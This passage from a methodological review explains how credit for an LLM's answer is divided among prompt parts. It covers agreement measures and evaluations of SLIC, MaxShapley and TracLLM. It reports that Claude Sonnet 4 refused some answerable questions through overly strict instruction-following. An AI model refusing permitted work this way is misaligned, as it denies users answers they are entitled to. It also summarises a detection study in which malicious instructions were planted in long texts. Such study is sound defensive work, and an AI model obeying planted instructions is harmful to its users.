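A judge that reads for meaning has advantages over removing parts of the prompt. It can detect that notes A and B mean the same thing, and that "half the standard dose" is useless without a standard dose, whereas a removal method has to infer both from scores. It also works from the prompt the model actually received, so nobody has to interpret answers to a prompt full of underscores. And it can handle parts that are hard to remove cleanly, such as an earlier turn in a conversation.

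The judge may report the parts that ought to have mattered rather than the parts that did, an objection Jacovi and Goldberg raised about human raters. This is a bigger problem in some cases than in others. Levy and colleagues used logic puzzles, maths problems and claims to check against evidence, where the answer is supposed to follow from particular statements. If the model solves these properly, it relies on the statements it ought to, which probably explains why untrained outside readers did so well.

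Outside readers were also fairly good at judging whether a misleading hint had changed an answer, which should be harder because such a hint ought not to matter. When Levy and colleagues added explicit hints to the fact-checking prompts, Claude Opus 4.6's estimates of whether the answer would have differed without the hint had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the truth. One possible reason is that a strong reader can often tell that the hinted answer is wrong, and a wrong answer that matches a hint probably came from it. Zhou and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their trivial matching rule scored at least 0.94 when the suggestion was wrong, but only 0.53 to 0.58 for the two Qwen models when it was right.

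The difficult case is therefore a correct answer that the prompt also contains, as when a document confirms that Berlin is the capital of Germany. If the model already knew the standard dose, notes A and B may have contributed nothing, but a judge would see the dose in note A and an answer that uses it, and would credit note A. The quickest way to check whether the notes mattered is to run the model with both removed. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, generating a single extra answer without the suggestion identified the cases where the suggestion had influenced the answer with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, well above any of the trained self-reports. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the extra answer was one of the four used to set the label.

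## How is agreement between two attributions measured?

In the dosing example, the notes have Shapley values of 3, 3 and 4. Leave-one-out gives them 0, 0 and 6, and the invented holistic judge gives them 5, 1 and 4. Which method is closer to the Shapley values depends on the measure of agreement. By one common measure, leave-one-out matches them perfectly and the judge does no better than chance. By another, leave-one-out's scores are twice as far from the Shapley values as the judge's.

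### Four measures

Kendall's tau-b compares the order of the parts, one pair at a time. A pair is concordant if both attributions put the same part ahead, and discordant if they put different parts ahead. SciPy's *kendalltau*, a function in a widely used Python library, calculates

τ_b = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + T) × (P + Q + U)]

where P is the number of concordant pairs and Q the number of discordant ones. T counts the pairs tied only in the first attribution, and U those tied only in the second. Pairs tied in both don't count at all. Identical orders score 1, reversed orders score −1, and random orders average 0.

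The three notes form three pairs. The Shapley values tie A with B and rank C above both. Leave-one-out gives the same ranking, so P = 2, the other counts are 0, and tau-b is 2/√(2 × 2) = 1. The judge ranks A first, C second and B third. This matches the Shapley order for B and C, reverses it for A and C, and breaks the tie between A and B. P, Q and T are therefore each 1, and tau-b is 0.

Spearman's rho replaces the scores with ranks and calculates how closely the ranks correlate. Without ties, the formula is

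ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [m(m² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between part i's two ranks. Tied parts share the average of their ranks, and the calculation then has to use Pearson's r, the ordinary correlation coefficient, on the ranks. This gives leave-one-out 1 and the judge 0, whereas the shortcut formula would wrongly give the judge 0.125. Because rho squares the differences, one part that moves a long way costs more than several small swaps. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore uses rho for overall trends and tau for the stability of individual rankings.

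L1 error adds up the differences between the scores themselves:

L1 = Σ |aᵢ − φᵢ|

where aᵢ is the method's score for part i and φᵢ is the reference score. Leave-one-out is off by 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 marks, and the judge by 2 + 2 + 0 = 4.

Jaccard@K compares only the top parts. Patel and colleagues compare T, the K sources with the most credit, with R, the K sources that people marked as relevant. The score is |T ∩ R| / |T ∪ R|, the number of sources in both sets divided by the number in either. R can also be the top K parts of a reference attribution. For the notes with K = 1, R contains only C, so leave-one-out scores 1 and the judge, which puts A first, scores 0. With K = 3, every method scores 1. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) instead divides the overlap by K. If two sets of two documents share one document, this gives 1/2 while Jaccard gives 1/3, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

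| Measure | Leave-one-out | Holistic judge | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-b | 1 | 0 | Sizes of the scores, and pairs tied in both lists |
| Rho | 1 | 0 | Sizes of the scores |
| L1 error (lower is better) | 8 | 4 | Whether the order is right |
| Jaccard@1 | 1 | 0 | Everything except which part is first |

The same reversal appears in Jiang and colleagues' main experiment, where leave-one-out has the higher tau-b and the holistic judge has the lower L1 error.

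Researchers often normalise scores so that they add up to a fixed total. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number changes only the L1 error. For example, scaling leave-one-out's scores to add up to 10 gives 0, 0 and 10 and raises its L1 error from 8 to 12. If a method's scores add up to a negative number, dividing by their sum reverses their order, and if they add up to zero, they can't be normalised this way. *Uncertainty Gating* ranks parts by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. A document that lowers the answer's mark by 5 would then rank above one that raises it by 4.

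### Ties

Ties are common in attributions because all the irrelevant documents should get zero. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, studied programs that score translations, but one of their examples also applies to credit among six documents. Suppose the reference scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One method gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which ranks the four tied documents and so gets six pairs wrong. Their tau-b scores are nearly the same, at 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues prefer to report the share of pairs that a method gets right, counting correct ties, which is 0.93 for the first method and 0.60 for the second.

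Tau-b is a problem for methods that return decimals, because they almost never produce exact ties. If a method scored the notes 3.01, 2.99 and 4, its L1 error would be only 0.02, but its tau-b would be 0.82, lower than leave-one-out's. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) recommends Pearson's r because such tiny differences barely affect it. But r is also exactly 1 for leave-one-out, despite the large errors in its scores. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change r, and leave-one-out's scores of 0, 0 and 6 are the reference scores of 3, 3 and 4 multiplied by 6, minus 18.

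Another solution is to treat nearly equal scores as tied. Deutsch and colleagues have a program choose the threshold that gives the best result. Patel and colleagues set credit below 0.05 to zero, which has a similar effect. This rule raised the tau-b between MaxShapley and exact Shapley values by up to 0.113, but changed Jaccard scores by at most 0.05.

If all the scores in either list are equal, tau-b is 0/0, and rho and r are undefined too. Jiang and colleagues report a tau-b of 0.000 for leave-one-out when every agent has a duplicate and every leave-one-out score is zero, presumably by convention. Many researchers instead drop such cases from the average, which can reward a worse method. Deutsch and colleagues showed this by rounding one program's scores so coarsely that they were all equal in many difficult cases. The average then excluded those cases and rose by a wide margin.

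L1 error is always defined, whereas tau-b is undefined when all the Shapley values are equal. This happens in Jiang and colleagues' cannabinoid example, where each of the three agents has a Shapley value of −3. Their own method, which uses a single run, assigned the whole −9 to one agent, for an L1 error of 3 + 6 + 3 = 12. The error can therefore exceed the number of points being divided, and cases with more points count for more in an average of raw L1 errors.

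### Choosing a measure

An engineer looking for the document behind a mistake mainly needs the top-ranked document to be right, so Jaccard@1 is the natural choice. Tau-b can be misleading here. With six untied documents, swapping the top two still gives a tau-b of 0.87 because 14 of 15 pairs stay in the right order, but the engineer would look at the wrong document first. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also reports rank-biased overlap, which compares whole rankings but gives more weight to the top.

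For ranking all the parts, tau-b and rho are both reasonable, but the share of correct pairs is better when many parts have zero credit. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) defines measures for cases where only a few parts matter to the user. One is the share of pairs in the same order among the features the user selects. A doctor could use it to check only whether C outranks A.

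Attributions used to divide a payment need to be compared by L1 error, because two attributions can rank the recipients in the same order and still give them very different amounts. When both lists are non-negative and have the same total, half the L1 error is the amount that goes to the wrong recipients. That amount is 2 of the 10 marks for the judge and 6 for leave-one-out after scaling to 10. The judge is therefore the better choice for payments despite its tau-b of 0, but it gives note B 1 mark instead of 3, so a publisher in B's position would lose two thirds of its money.

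Patel and colleagues intend their credit scores for paying publishers, but they evaluate the scores with Jaccard@K and tau-b. Neither measure would change if the top publisher's share rose from 40% to 90% and the ranking stayed the same. Their evaluation therefore supports using the scores to pick out relevant sources much better than it supports using them to set payments.

### Chance, averages and labels

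Three untied parts have six possible orders. Compared with a fixed reference order, one has a tau of 1, two have 1/3, two have −1/3 and one has −1. A random order matches the reference exactly one time in six, so a good result on a single case is very weak evidence. Over 50 such cases, a random method's average tau would usually fall between −0.18 and 0.18, so a high average is unlikely to arise by chance.

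Choosing documents at random gives an average Jaccard@K of 0.24 when two of six documents are relevant and two are chosen, and 0.52 when four are relevant and four are chosen. This increase may partly explain why *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found that agreement rose with K for pairs of methods with low to medium agreement.

Averages can hide failures. The average tau is 0.8 when tau is 1 in seven cases out of ten and 1/3 in the other three, but also when the order is perfect in nine cases and exactly reversed in the tenth. Patel and colleagues plot the whole distribution of Jaccard scores for this method, which makes such failures visible.

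Researchers should also calculate the correlation within each case before averaging across cases, as *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* does. If they pool the parts from all cases, a method can get a high correlation just by giving larger scores in cases where more marks are available.

Patel and colleagues call a tau-b of at least 0.26 moderate, 0.49 strong and 0.71 very strong, while noting that no standard exists. They took these thresholds from SAS's *Weak or strong?* (2023), a blog post by the statistician Rick Wicklin. Wicklin started from cut-offs of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 that a medical article had suggested for Pearson's r, and converted them with the formula

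τ = (2/π) × arcsin(r)

The conversion from tau to r holds for normally distributed data, which credit scores with many zeros are not. It is still a useful reminder that tau tends to be lower than r or rho for the same data. For example, a tau of 0.5 corresponds to an r of about 0.7. Wicklin says he doesn't advocate any one set of cut-offs, and by these labels, a random order of three untied parts shows at least "moderate" agreement half the time.

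### How high could agreement go?

The reference also changes between runs, because the LLM's answers vary randomly and the judges are unstable. A method can agree with the reference better than a rerun does, since both runs contain noise, while a good method might contain very little.

If two runs correlate at r, a method that returned the exact noise-free values would be expected to correlate at √r with either run. This limit is called the noise ceiling. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) gives it for ratings by people, and the same reasoning applies to attributions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives an example in which a reliability of 0.40 allows a correlation of up to about 0.63.

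Averaging several runs raises the ceiling. *SCRIBE* (2026) uses the Spearman–Brown formula, by which the average of k runs has a reliability of

r_k = k r / [1 + (k − 1) r]

If two runs correlate at 0.64, the ceiling for one run is √0.64 = 0.80. The average of three runs has a reliability of 0.84 and a ceiling of 0.92.

To estimate the ceiling, a researcher has to calculate the reference at least twice for every case. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks scored by LLMs, points out that noise can't be measured from a single run, and uses three. Each run must repeat every step that can vary, including writing new answers if the reference uses them.

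The square-root rule applies to correlations such as r. L1 error has a floor instead, which equals the average L1 error between two runs divided by √2 if the noise is independent and normally distributed. For example, if each score in the dosing table is typically off by 1 mark, two runs of the Shapley values would differ by about 2.3 marks in total, and even a perfect method would have an average L1 error of 1.6 against one run. Tau-b has no equally simple rule, but comparing each run with the average of the others gives a rough idea of what a good method could reach.

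A method can still score above the ceiling, either by luck in a small sample or because it shares the reference's errors. For example, if a program calculates leave-one-out from the same stored scores as the Shapley values, a judge's mistake on the full prompt affects both. Using fresh scores for the method avoids this.

Some researchers set a minimum for agreement between reruns. *XU-RS* (2026) requires repeated attributions to reach a median rho of 0.90 between rankings of the prompt's sections and an average overlap of 75% among the top 20 tokens. As with repeat judging, passing such a test shows only that the result is repeatable.

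### Intervals over cases

An average also depends on which cases the researcher happened to test. A bootstrap interval estimates how much:

1. From 50 cases, draw 50 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Average the agreement scores of the cases drawn.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

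The draw has to use whole cases, because the scores of the parts within a case depend on each other. For the method that gets nine cases in ten perfectly right and reverses the tenth, the interval is 0.4 to 1.0 with ten cases and 0.64 to 0.96 with 50. To compare two methods, the researcher should draw the same cases for both and calculate an interval for the difference between their averages.

These intervals don't cover mistakes that a judge would make whichever cases were used. *Ask Which, Not How Good* separates out the error that arises when a judge favours particular systems, and shows that it can be reduced only by adding judges, not by adding test items.

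### Kappa and AUROC

When an LLM judge grades finished explanations, researchers compare its verdicts with an expert's. The percentage of matching verdicts is misleading if one verdict is much more common than the other. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), a legal expert read passages that two automatic methods had selected to explain predictions about court cases. The expert found at least 16 of the 20 sets of passages insufficient. A judge that rejected every set without reading it would agree with the expert at least 80% of the time.

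Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the judge that rejects everything, because its p_o equals p_e. The highest kappa that Namazov and colleagues report for sufficiency is 0.40, for Llama 3.1 70B, with a bootstrap interval from 0.05 to 0.71. The interval is wide because there were only 30 sets of passages, including ten chosen by another expert.

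Patel and colleagues report the agreement between their two annotators only as percentages, from 85% to 92%. If each annotator marked a third of the sources as relevant, they would agree 56% of the time by chance, and kappa would be between 0.66 and 0.82. That is still good agreement, but the raw percentages overstate it.

If the judge gives each explanation a score, a common alternative is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen good explanation scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. If two good explanations score 9 and 6, and two bad ones score 7 and 3, the good explanation scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. The proportion of good explanations in the test doesn't affect the expected result. But AUROC depends only on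 the order of the scores, so a judge that gives every good explanation 9 and every bad one 8 gets a perfect AUROC, even though it would approve all of them at a pass mark of 5.

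## How close do cheaper methods come to exact Shapley values?

Calculating exact Shapley values is practical only when there are few parts. Jiang and colleagues and Patel and colleagues calculated exact values for small cases and measured how closely methods that need less computation matched them. Jiang and colleagues divided the credit among agents that contributed to a joint text, and Patel and colleagues among documents in a prompt. Each group also introduced a method in which an LLM reads the complete texts and a program calculates Shapley values from what the LLM reports, which avoids scoring the other combinations of parts.

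### Tracing support through a finished text

Jiang and colleagues call their method SLIC, for Semantic Logic Inversion for Contribution. It goes through the rubric one criterion at a time:

1. Trace the support. An LLM finds the statement that triggers the criterion and the earlier statements that led to it, and records which agent made each one.
2. Simplify the logic. A program turns this record into a rule about agents, such as "A and B together, or C alone", and removes anything unnecessary. "B alone, or A and B together" becomes "B", because A makes no difference.
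3. Divide the credit. The program works out the Shapley values that follow from the rule and the criterion's points.

For the last step, the program writes each rule as a sum of products. Let x_A be 1 if agent A takes part and 0 if not. "A and B" is then x_A x_B, and "A or B" is x_A + x_B − x_A x_B, where the last term prevents double counting. Shapley's rule splits each product equally among the agents in it, so agent i receives

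φᵢ = Σₖ wₖ × Σ_{T ∋ i} cₖ(T) / |T|

where wₖ is the number of points for criterion k, T is a set of agents that includes i, and cₖ(T) is the coefficient of the product of exactly those agents.

The same arithmetic works for the doctor's notes. Stating the standard dose earns 4 points and requires A or B, so A and B each get 4 × (1 − 1/2) = 2. Recommending half that dose earns 6 points and requires C together with A or B. That rule is x_A x_C + x_B x_C − x_A x_B x_C, which gives A and B 6 × (1/2 − 1/3) = 1 each and C 6 × (1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3) = 4. The totals for A, B and C are 3, 3 and 4, which are the exact Shapley values.

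This worked because the rules were right. Jiang and colleagues prove that SLIC matches the exact values if the score depends only on which agents take part, the text shows everything relevant, and no agent's text cancels out another's. The proof doesn't cover whether an LLM can find the right rules, which they tested by experiment.

### Results for three and four agents

The main test used 50 HealthBench cases with at least seven criteria each. As before, three agents wrote independently, and the reference Shapley values came from rejudging every combination of their texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored them, did SLIC's tracing and served as the holistic judge, all at temperature 0. Jiang and colleagues describe the holistic judge's task but don't print its prompt, so it is hard to say whether a better prompt would have helped.

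They also ran a smaller comparison with four agents. In the table, calls are the average number of LLM calls per case.

| Method | Tau-b, 3 agents | L1 error, 3 agents | Calls, 3 agents | Tau-b, 4 agents | L1 error, 4 agents | Calls, 4 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 95.9 | 1 | 0 | 207.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.575 | 15.08 | 54.8 | 0.443 | 14.43 | 69.0 |
| Holistic judge | 0.479 | 12.90 | 13.7 | 0.499 | 7.47 | 13.8 |
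| SLIC | 0.814 | 6.61 | 13.7 | 0.665 | 5.70 | 13.8 |

SLIC comes closest on both measures. It needs 86% fewer calls than computing the exact values with three agents and 93% fewer with four, not counting the repeat judging that Jiang and colleagues used to find and drop disputed criteria.

The L1 errors are in rubric points, so they need to be compared with the total number of points being divided. Another of the paper's tests, in which every agent has an identical copy, suggests what that total was. Leave-one-out gives every agent zero in this test, so its L1 error equals the total size of the reference scores, which was 21.18 points with three agents and 17.00 with four. If the reference scores were the same in the main test, SLIC's error was 31% of the total with three agents and 34% with four, compared with 61% and 44% for the holistic judge and 71% and 85% for leave-one-out.

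SLIC is therefore good at ranking three agents but still assigns a fair amount of credit to the wrong ones. Its lead over the holistic judge is smaller with four agents. Jiang and colleagues give no intervals for these averages and don't say how many four-agent cases they used, so the smaller lead could be due to chance.

They present the test with copies as evidence that SLIC copes with redundancy. But the figures they report in that test for SLIC and the holistic judge match those in the main test to the last digit. They seem to have carried the figures over instead of running both methods on the duplicated agents.

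Jiang and colleagues also report that SLIC recovered the right logic for 150 of 175 criteria (86%). They don't explain how they arrived at 175, even though 50 cases averaging 13.7 criteria each would contain about 685.

### Errors in the traced rules

Jiang and colleagues found that, in cases with large errors, SLIC often misses one of two independent sources. In the leishmaniasis case, SLIC gave all 7 points to agent A instead of splitting them between A and B. Agent A had written that the ulcers should raise a strong suspicion of leishmaniasis, while B had stated it as the diagnosis. During the tracing, the LLM judged that B's firm diagnosis didn't satisfy a criterion about what the ulcers "may indicate". The same model had accepted B's text when scoring it alone, so this error is also partly due to the judge's instability.

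Penalties cause other errors. One criterion deducts 10 points unless the answer recommends immediate medical attention without conditions. Agent A attached conditions, and B and C gave no such advice, so every combination of agents fails. But under SLIC's rule, B or C would pass as long as A was absent. In the cannabinoid case, SLIC gave the whole penalty to the agent that had called the patches a "last resort". In both cases the LLM blamed the agent that had written something objectionable and excused the agents whose omissions left no statement to trace.

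SLIC can also fail in a way that this experiment could not reveal, because it traces only the criteria that the finished text triggers. Suppose the dosing rubric includes the 6-point penalty for recommending a full dose. The answer from all three notes doesn't trigger that penalty, so SLIC would ignore it and return 3, 3 and 4 instead of 1, 1 and 8. The theorem rules out such cases by assuming that no part cancels another's effect. Jiang and colleagues designed their workflow to fit that assumption, but adding a note to a prompt can easily violate it.

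### Do the traced links hold up?

Jiang and colleagues also studied four workflows in which agents do build on each other's work: meeting summaries, numerical reasoning, legal rules and medical safety. They picked 160 links that the LLM had traced, each from a set of earlier statements to a later one. For each link, they removed the earlier statements, including any repetitions, and reran the later agent three times. They also tried a rewrite that kept the same content.

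The later statement appeared 96% of the time with the original text and after the harmless rewrite, but only 2% of the time after the removal. Of the 160 links, 149 met the paper's criteria. This is good evidence that the links SLIC finds are usually real. The test doesn't measure how many links SLIC misses, and a missed link was the problem in the leishmaniasis case.

When Jiang and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with four other LLMs, three of them traced very different links, with less than 10% in common with Gemini's. For example, one model might treat a patient's bleeding risk and the reduced dose as a single step, while another treats them as two. The resulting rankings of agents still had correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 with the original ones. The rankings depend only on which agent did the work, so many differences in the details don't affect them.

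These workflows have no exact Shapley values to compare with, so Jiang and colleagues compared SLIC's scores with the damage from removing each agent or corrupting its output. The average rank correlation was 0.81 for removal and 0.87 for moderate or severe corruption. Each correlation is based on the average scores of only five agents, and one of the five just passes text along and gets no credit, which makes the ranking easier.

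Comparing ranks also misses large differences in size. In the medical workflow, the agent that recommends the next step gets 22% of SLIC's credit, but removing it causes 78% of the total damage measured by removing agents one at a time. In another workflow, a final agent that only merges and formats the other agents' work gets very little credit, yet corrupting it can ruin the whole answer. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a flaw in the workflow, which gives too much control to an agent that contributes little. Even if so, anyone using the scores to decide which agents to guard most carefully would choose the wrong ones.

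These results are mostly suggestive for prompt passages. Agents leave a written record, so an LLM can trace which statement led to which. When a model is given three notes and writes an answer, it leaves no such record unless it also writes out its reasoning. SLIC would have to infer the connection from how well the notes match the answer, so it could not distinguish a note the model used from one that repeats information the model learned in training.

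### MaxShapley: key points and support scores

Patel and colleagues work with documents in a prompt, so their comparison is much closer to the doctor's notes. Their method, MaxShapley, starts from the answer that the user sees:

1. An LLM splits the answer into key points and merges any that repeat each other.
2. The LLM scores how well each document supports each key point, from 0 for no support to 1 for complete support.
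3. A program divides the credit for each key point among the documents and adds up the results.

One question is what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The answer's two key points are that Shirley Temple played the part and that she served as Chief of Protocol of the United States. A document about the film might score 1 on the first point and 0 on the second. The LLM's scoring prompt specifies that being on the same topic doesn't count as support.

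The value of a set of documents S is

v(S) = Σⱼ wⱼ × max_{i ∈ S} uᵢⱼ

where uᵢⱼ is document i's support score for key point j, and wⱼ is that key point's weight. Each key point counts only its best supporting document in the set, and the sum then runs over all the key points. In the experiments, every key point has the same weight.

This value function makes exact Shapley values easy to calculate. Suppose documents X, Y and Z support a key point with scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The program sorts the scores, cuts the range from 0 to 0.9 into slices, and divides each slice equally among the documents whose scores reach it.

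| Slice | Size | Documents that reach it | X gets | Y gets | Z gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | X, Y, Z | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 | Y, Z | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.3 | Z | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.9 | | 0.067 | 0.267 | 0.567 |

These are Shapley values because, when documents join in a random order, each slice goes to the first document that reaches it. Y and Z are equally likely to be the first to reach the slice from 0.2 to 0.6, so each gets half of it on average. Shapley values are additive, so the program can handle each key point separately and add up the results.

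With six documents and two key points, MaxShapley needs 12 support scores, while computing exact Shapley values takes 64 new answers and 64 judgments. Each extra document adds a fixed amount of work to MaxShapley but doubles the work of computing exact values.

However, the support scores can't show that one document is useful only alongside another. In the dosing example, the answer's key points might be the standard dose and the patient's need for half of it. Notes A and B fully support the first, and C fully supports the second. If each key point is worth 5 marks, MaxShapley gives A 2.5, B 2.5 and C 5, not far from the exact 3, 3 and 4. But its value function gives C alone 5 marks, although the model's answer from C alone earned 0. Under this function, a document never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one, so the function can't represent C becoming useful only once A or B is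 present.

Many of the questions in the experiments need facts from two documents. On these questions, exact Shapley values and MaxShapley can assign the same credit for different reasons. If the model can answer only with both documents, the exact Shapley values split the credit equally. MaxShapley also splits it equally if each document supports one of two key points. However, the two methods' value functions give different results when one document is missing.

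### How MaxShapley compares with exact values

Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 100 questions from HotPotQA, 100 from MuSiQUE and 95 from MS MARCO. Questions in the first two sets require reasoning across Wikipedia pages, while MS MARCO has messier passages from the web. Each question came with six documents, and two annotators labelled which were relevant. The reference was FullShapley, the exact Shapley values computed from new answers. The main results use GPT-4.1 nano, a small model.

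| Dataset | MaxShapley's tau-b with exact values | Tokens KernelSHAP needs for the same tau-b |
|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Strong (0.49 or more) | 7–9 times as many |
| MuSiQUE | Strong (0.49 or more) | 7–9 times as many |
| MS MARCO | Moderate (0.26 or more) | 4 times as many |

A tau-b of around 0.5 is clearly better than chance but much too low for MaxShapley to replace the exact values. If there were no ties, MaxShapley would reverse the order of about a quarter of the pairs, though noise in the reference may account for some of that.

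The results look better against the human labels. On MuSiQUE, MaxShapley reached a Jaccard score of 0.88 with 5.4% of FullShapley's tokens. For a similar score, KernelSHAP needed at least 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley, and sampling random orders needed 15 to 20 times as many. On HotPotQA, leave-one-out scored 0.52 with about 15,000 tokens when Patel and colleagues removed whole documents. When they removed single sentences and averaged the effects, it used 50,000 tokens and scored only 0.26, about what random choices would get if two of the six documents were relevant.

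The comparison makes the sampling methods look worse than they are. FullShapley uses about 18.5 times as many tokens as MaxShapley, and KernelSHAP uses 15 times as many, so KernelSHAP saves very little over the exact calculation. Six documents have only 64 subsets, which leaves little to gain from sampling. FullShapley also reused a score whenever the same documents came up again, while the sampling methods treated the same documents in a different order as a new prompt. In a test on ten questions, treating each order as new tripled the number of tokens. MaxShapley's advantage would probably be smaller if all the methods had reused scores in the same way. That advantage should grow with more documents, though, because MaxShapley's token use grows linearly and KernelSHAP's grows faster.

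On 30 questions from each dataset, skipping the step that merges repeated key points raised the Jaccard score on MuSiQUE from 0.76 to 0.89, but lowered it on HotPotQA from 0.83 to 0.81 and on MS MARCO from 0.78 to 0.73. Using a stronger model didn't always help, because Claude Sonnet 4 followed the instruction not to fill gaps from its own knowledge so strictly that it refused to answer some questions that the documents could answer. On all 2,417 answerable questions in MuSiQUE's development set, many of which need three or more facts, the average Jaccard score was above 0.70 but lower than on the main sample.

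### Why a method can beat its own reference

On HotPotQA and MS MARCO, MaxShapley matched the human labels better than FullShapley did. This seems odd if FullShapley is the standard MaxShapley is meant to approximate.

Patel and colleagues attribute it to noise. FullShapley compares scores for dozens of newly written answers, and its judge can score two equivalent answers very differently, as with the memoirist. MaxShapley keeps one answer and scores only how well each document supports each key point, so its scores aren't affected by differences in wording between answers.

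Noise is probably only part of the explanation, because the human labels also measure something closer to what MaxShapley measures. The annotators marked whether a document was relevant to the question, and MaxShapley uses an LLM to judge whether a document supports the answer. Both can be judged by reading the text, whereas FullShapley measures whether the model's answer improves when the document is present. The document about Berlin would get credit from both the annotators and MaxShapley, but perhaps almost none from FullShapley. A method that agrees better with the labels may therefore be a worse measure of counterfactual effect.

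MaxShapley never runs the model without a document, so it measures support. This sometimes helps. MaxShapley should find the joke comment about glue on pizza, which fully supported the bad advice, whereas FullShapley's judge could penalise the comment for leading to a wrong answer. But MaxShapley would miss a sentence that the model misread, since that sentence doesn't support the false statement it caused.

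Paying publishers according to these scores could also reward duplication. Suppose the owner of document Z, which scored 0.9, publishes an identical copy and the search engine retrieves both. Each copy now gets 0.333, so the owner's total rises from 0.567 to 0.667 while X and Y lose credit, even though the copy adds nothing to the answer. Exact Shapley values have the same weakness because they also divide credit equally among interchangeable parts. A search engine that paid publishers this way would need to detect copies first.

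### Shortcuts for longer prompts

Other researchers have tried to cut the cost for prompts with far more than six parts, but they judge success in different ways.

| Method | What it uses to save work | Parts | What researchers compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIC | Support traced through one text | Agents' contributions | Exact Shapley values |
| MaxShapley | Support scores for key points | Retrieved documents | Exact Shapley values and human labels |
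| TracLLM | Groups of passages | Prompt passages | Passages planted by the researchers |
| TokenShapley | A simpler stand-in for the model | Tokens in the prompt | Benchmark labels |
| Proxy explanations | A cheaper LLM | Words or examples in the prompt | The expensive model's answers to altered prompts |

Of these methods, only MaxShapley has been compared with exact Shapley values for passages in a prompt. TracLLM and proxy explanations were also tested on prompts, but those tests measured whether a method finds influential parts or predicts the model's behaviour. A method can do either without dividing credit as Shapley's rule does.

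According to Patel and colleagues, *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) found that KernelSHAP was more accurate and more efficient than the other Shapley-based methods it tested on retrieved documents. This supports using KernelSHAP when there are too many documents for an exact calculation and the effect of removing them matters.

TracLLM, Wang and colleagues' method, searches for the few passages that matter most. With 200 passages and a target of five, it starts with eight groups of 25, scores each group as a single part, and keeps the best five. It then halves those groups, scores the halves, and repeats until each remaining group is a single passage. This takes six rounds with at most ten groups each, so it never estimates Shapley values for 200 parts at once.

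Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in long texts and checked whether each method could find the passages that contained them. The table shows results for stories averaging 18,409 words, with five planted instructions. Precision is the share of returned passages that contained planted text, and recall is the share of passages containing planted text that the method returned.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per answer |
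|---|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone | 0.95 | 0.83 | 5 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.21 | 0.18 | 464 |
| Shapley values from 5 orders | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1,043 |
| Shapley values from 20 orders | 0.93 | 0.82 | 4,280 |
| TracLLM | 0.96 | 0.84 | 645 |

TracLLM matches the larger Shapley sample in less than a sixth of the time. Scoring each passage alone does just as well in five seconds, because each planted instruction is enough to produce the malicious answer by itself. TracLLM's extra computation helps when passages depend on each other. In a test where two planted texts only worked together, TracLLM had a recall of 0.95, compared with 0.14 for scoring passages alone.

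Wang and colleagues also prove that TracLLM with Shapley values finds all the responsible passages if the answer requires every one of them, or if any one of them is enough, provided the target number is large enough. The dosing example fits neither condition, since its answer requires C and either A or B.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calculates exact Shapley values for a much simpler model that stands in for the LLM. For each token in the answer, this model finds places in the prompt where the preceding words are similar, then takes a vote among the tokens that come next in those places. The score is 1 if the vote picks the answer's token and 0 if it doesn't. The model is simple enough to make exact Shapley values feasible even for thousands of tokens. Xiao and colleagues report 11–23% higher accuracy than earlier methods on two benchmarks for tracing individual words.

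The values are exact for the vote, which may work quite differently from the LLM. A prompt token can get positive credit only if it is identical to the answer's token. If notes A and B give the standard dose as 10 mg, note C says to halve it, and the model answers 5 mg, no token in the notes can get positive credit for the "5". The method is much better suited to names and dates that a model copies from its sources than to conclusions it works out.

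In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) run the usual removal methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, on a cheaper LLM. Each explanation takes 1,000 altered inputs, so explaining 50 examples with GPT-4o would cost over $100. Before relying on a cheaper model, they test on up to 50 inputs whether its explanations predict the expensive model's outputs at least 90% as well as the expensive model's own explanations do. They then use the cheaper model to explain only the inputs where both models give the same answer, and use the expensive model for the rest.

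They report an average saving of 90.5% for GPT-4o. That figure matches their cost ratios when a small local model counts as free. At commercial prices, their ratios for the best proxies imply a saving of about 87%. The saving is smallest for exam questions, probably because the models disagree more often on them.

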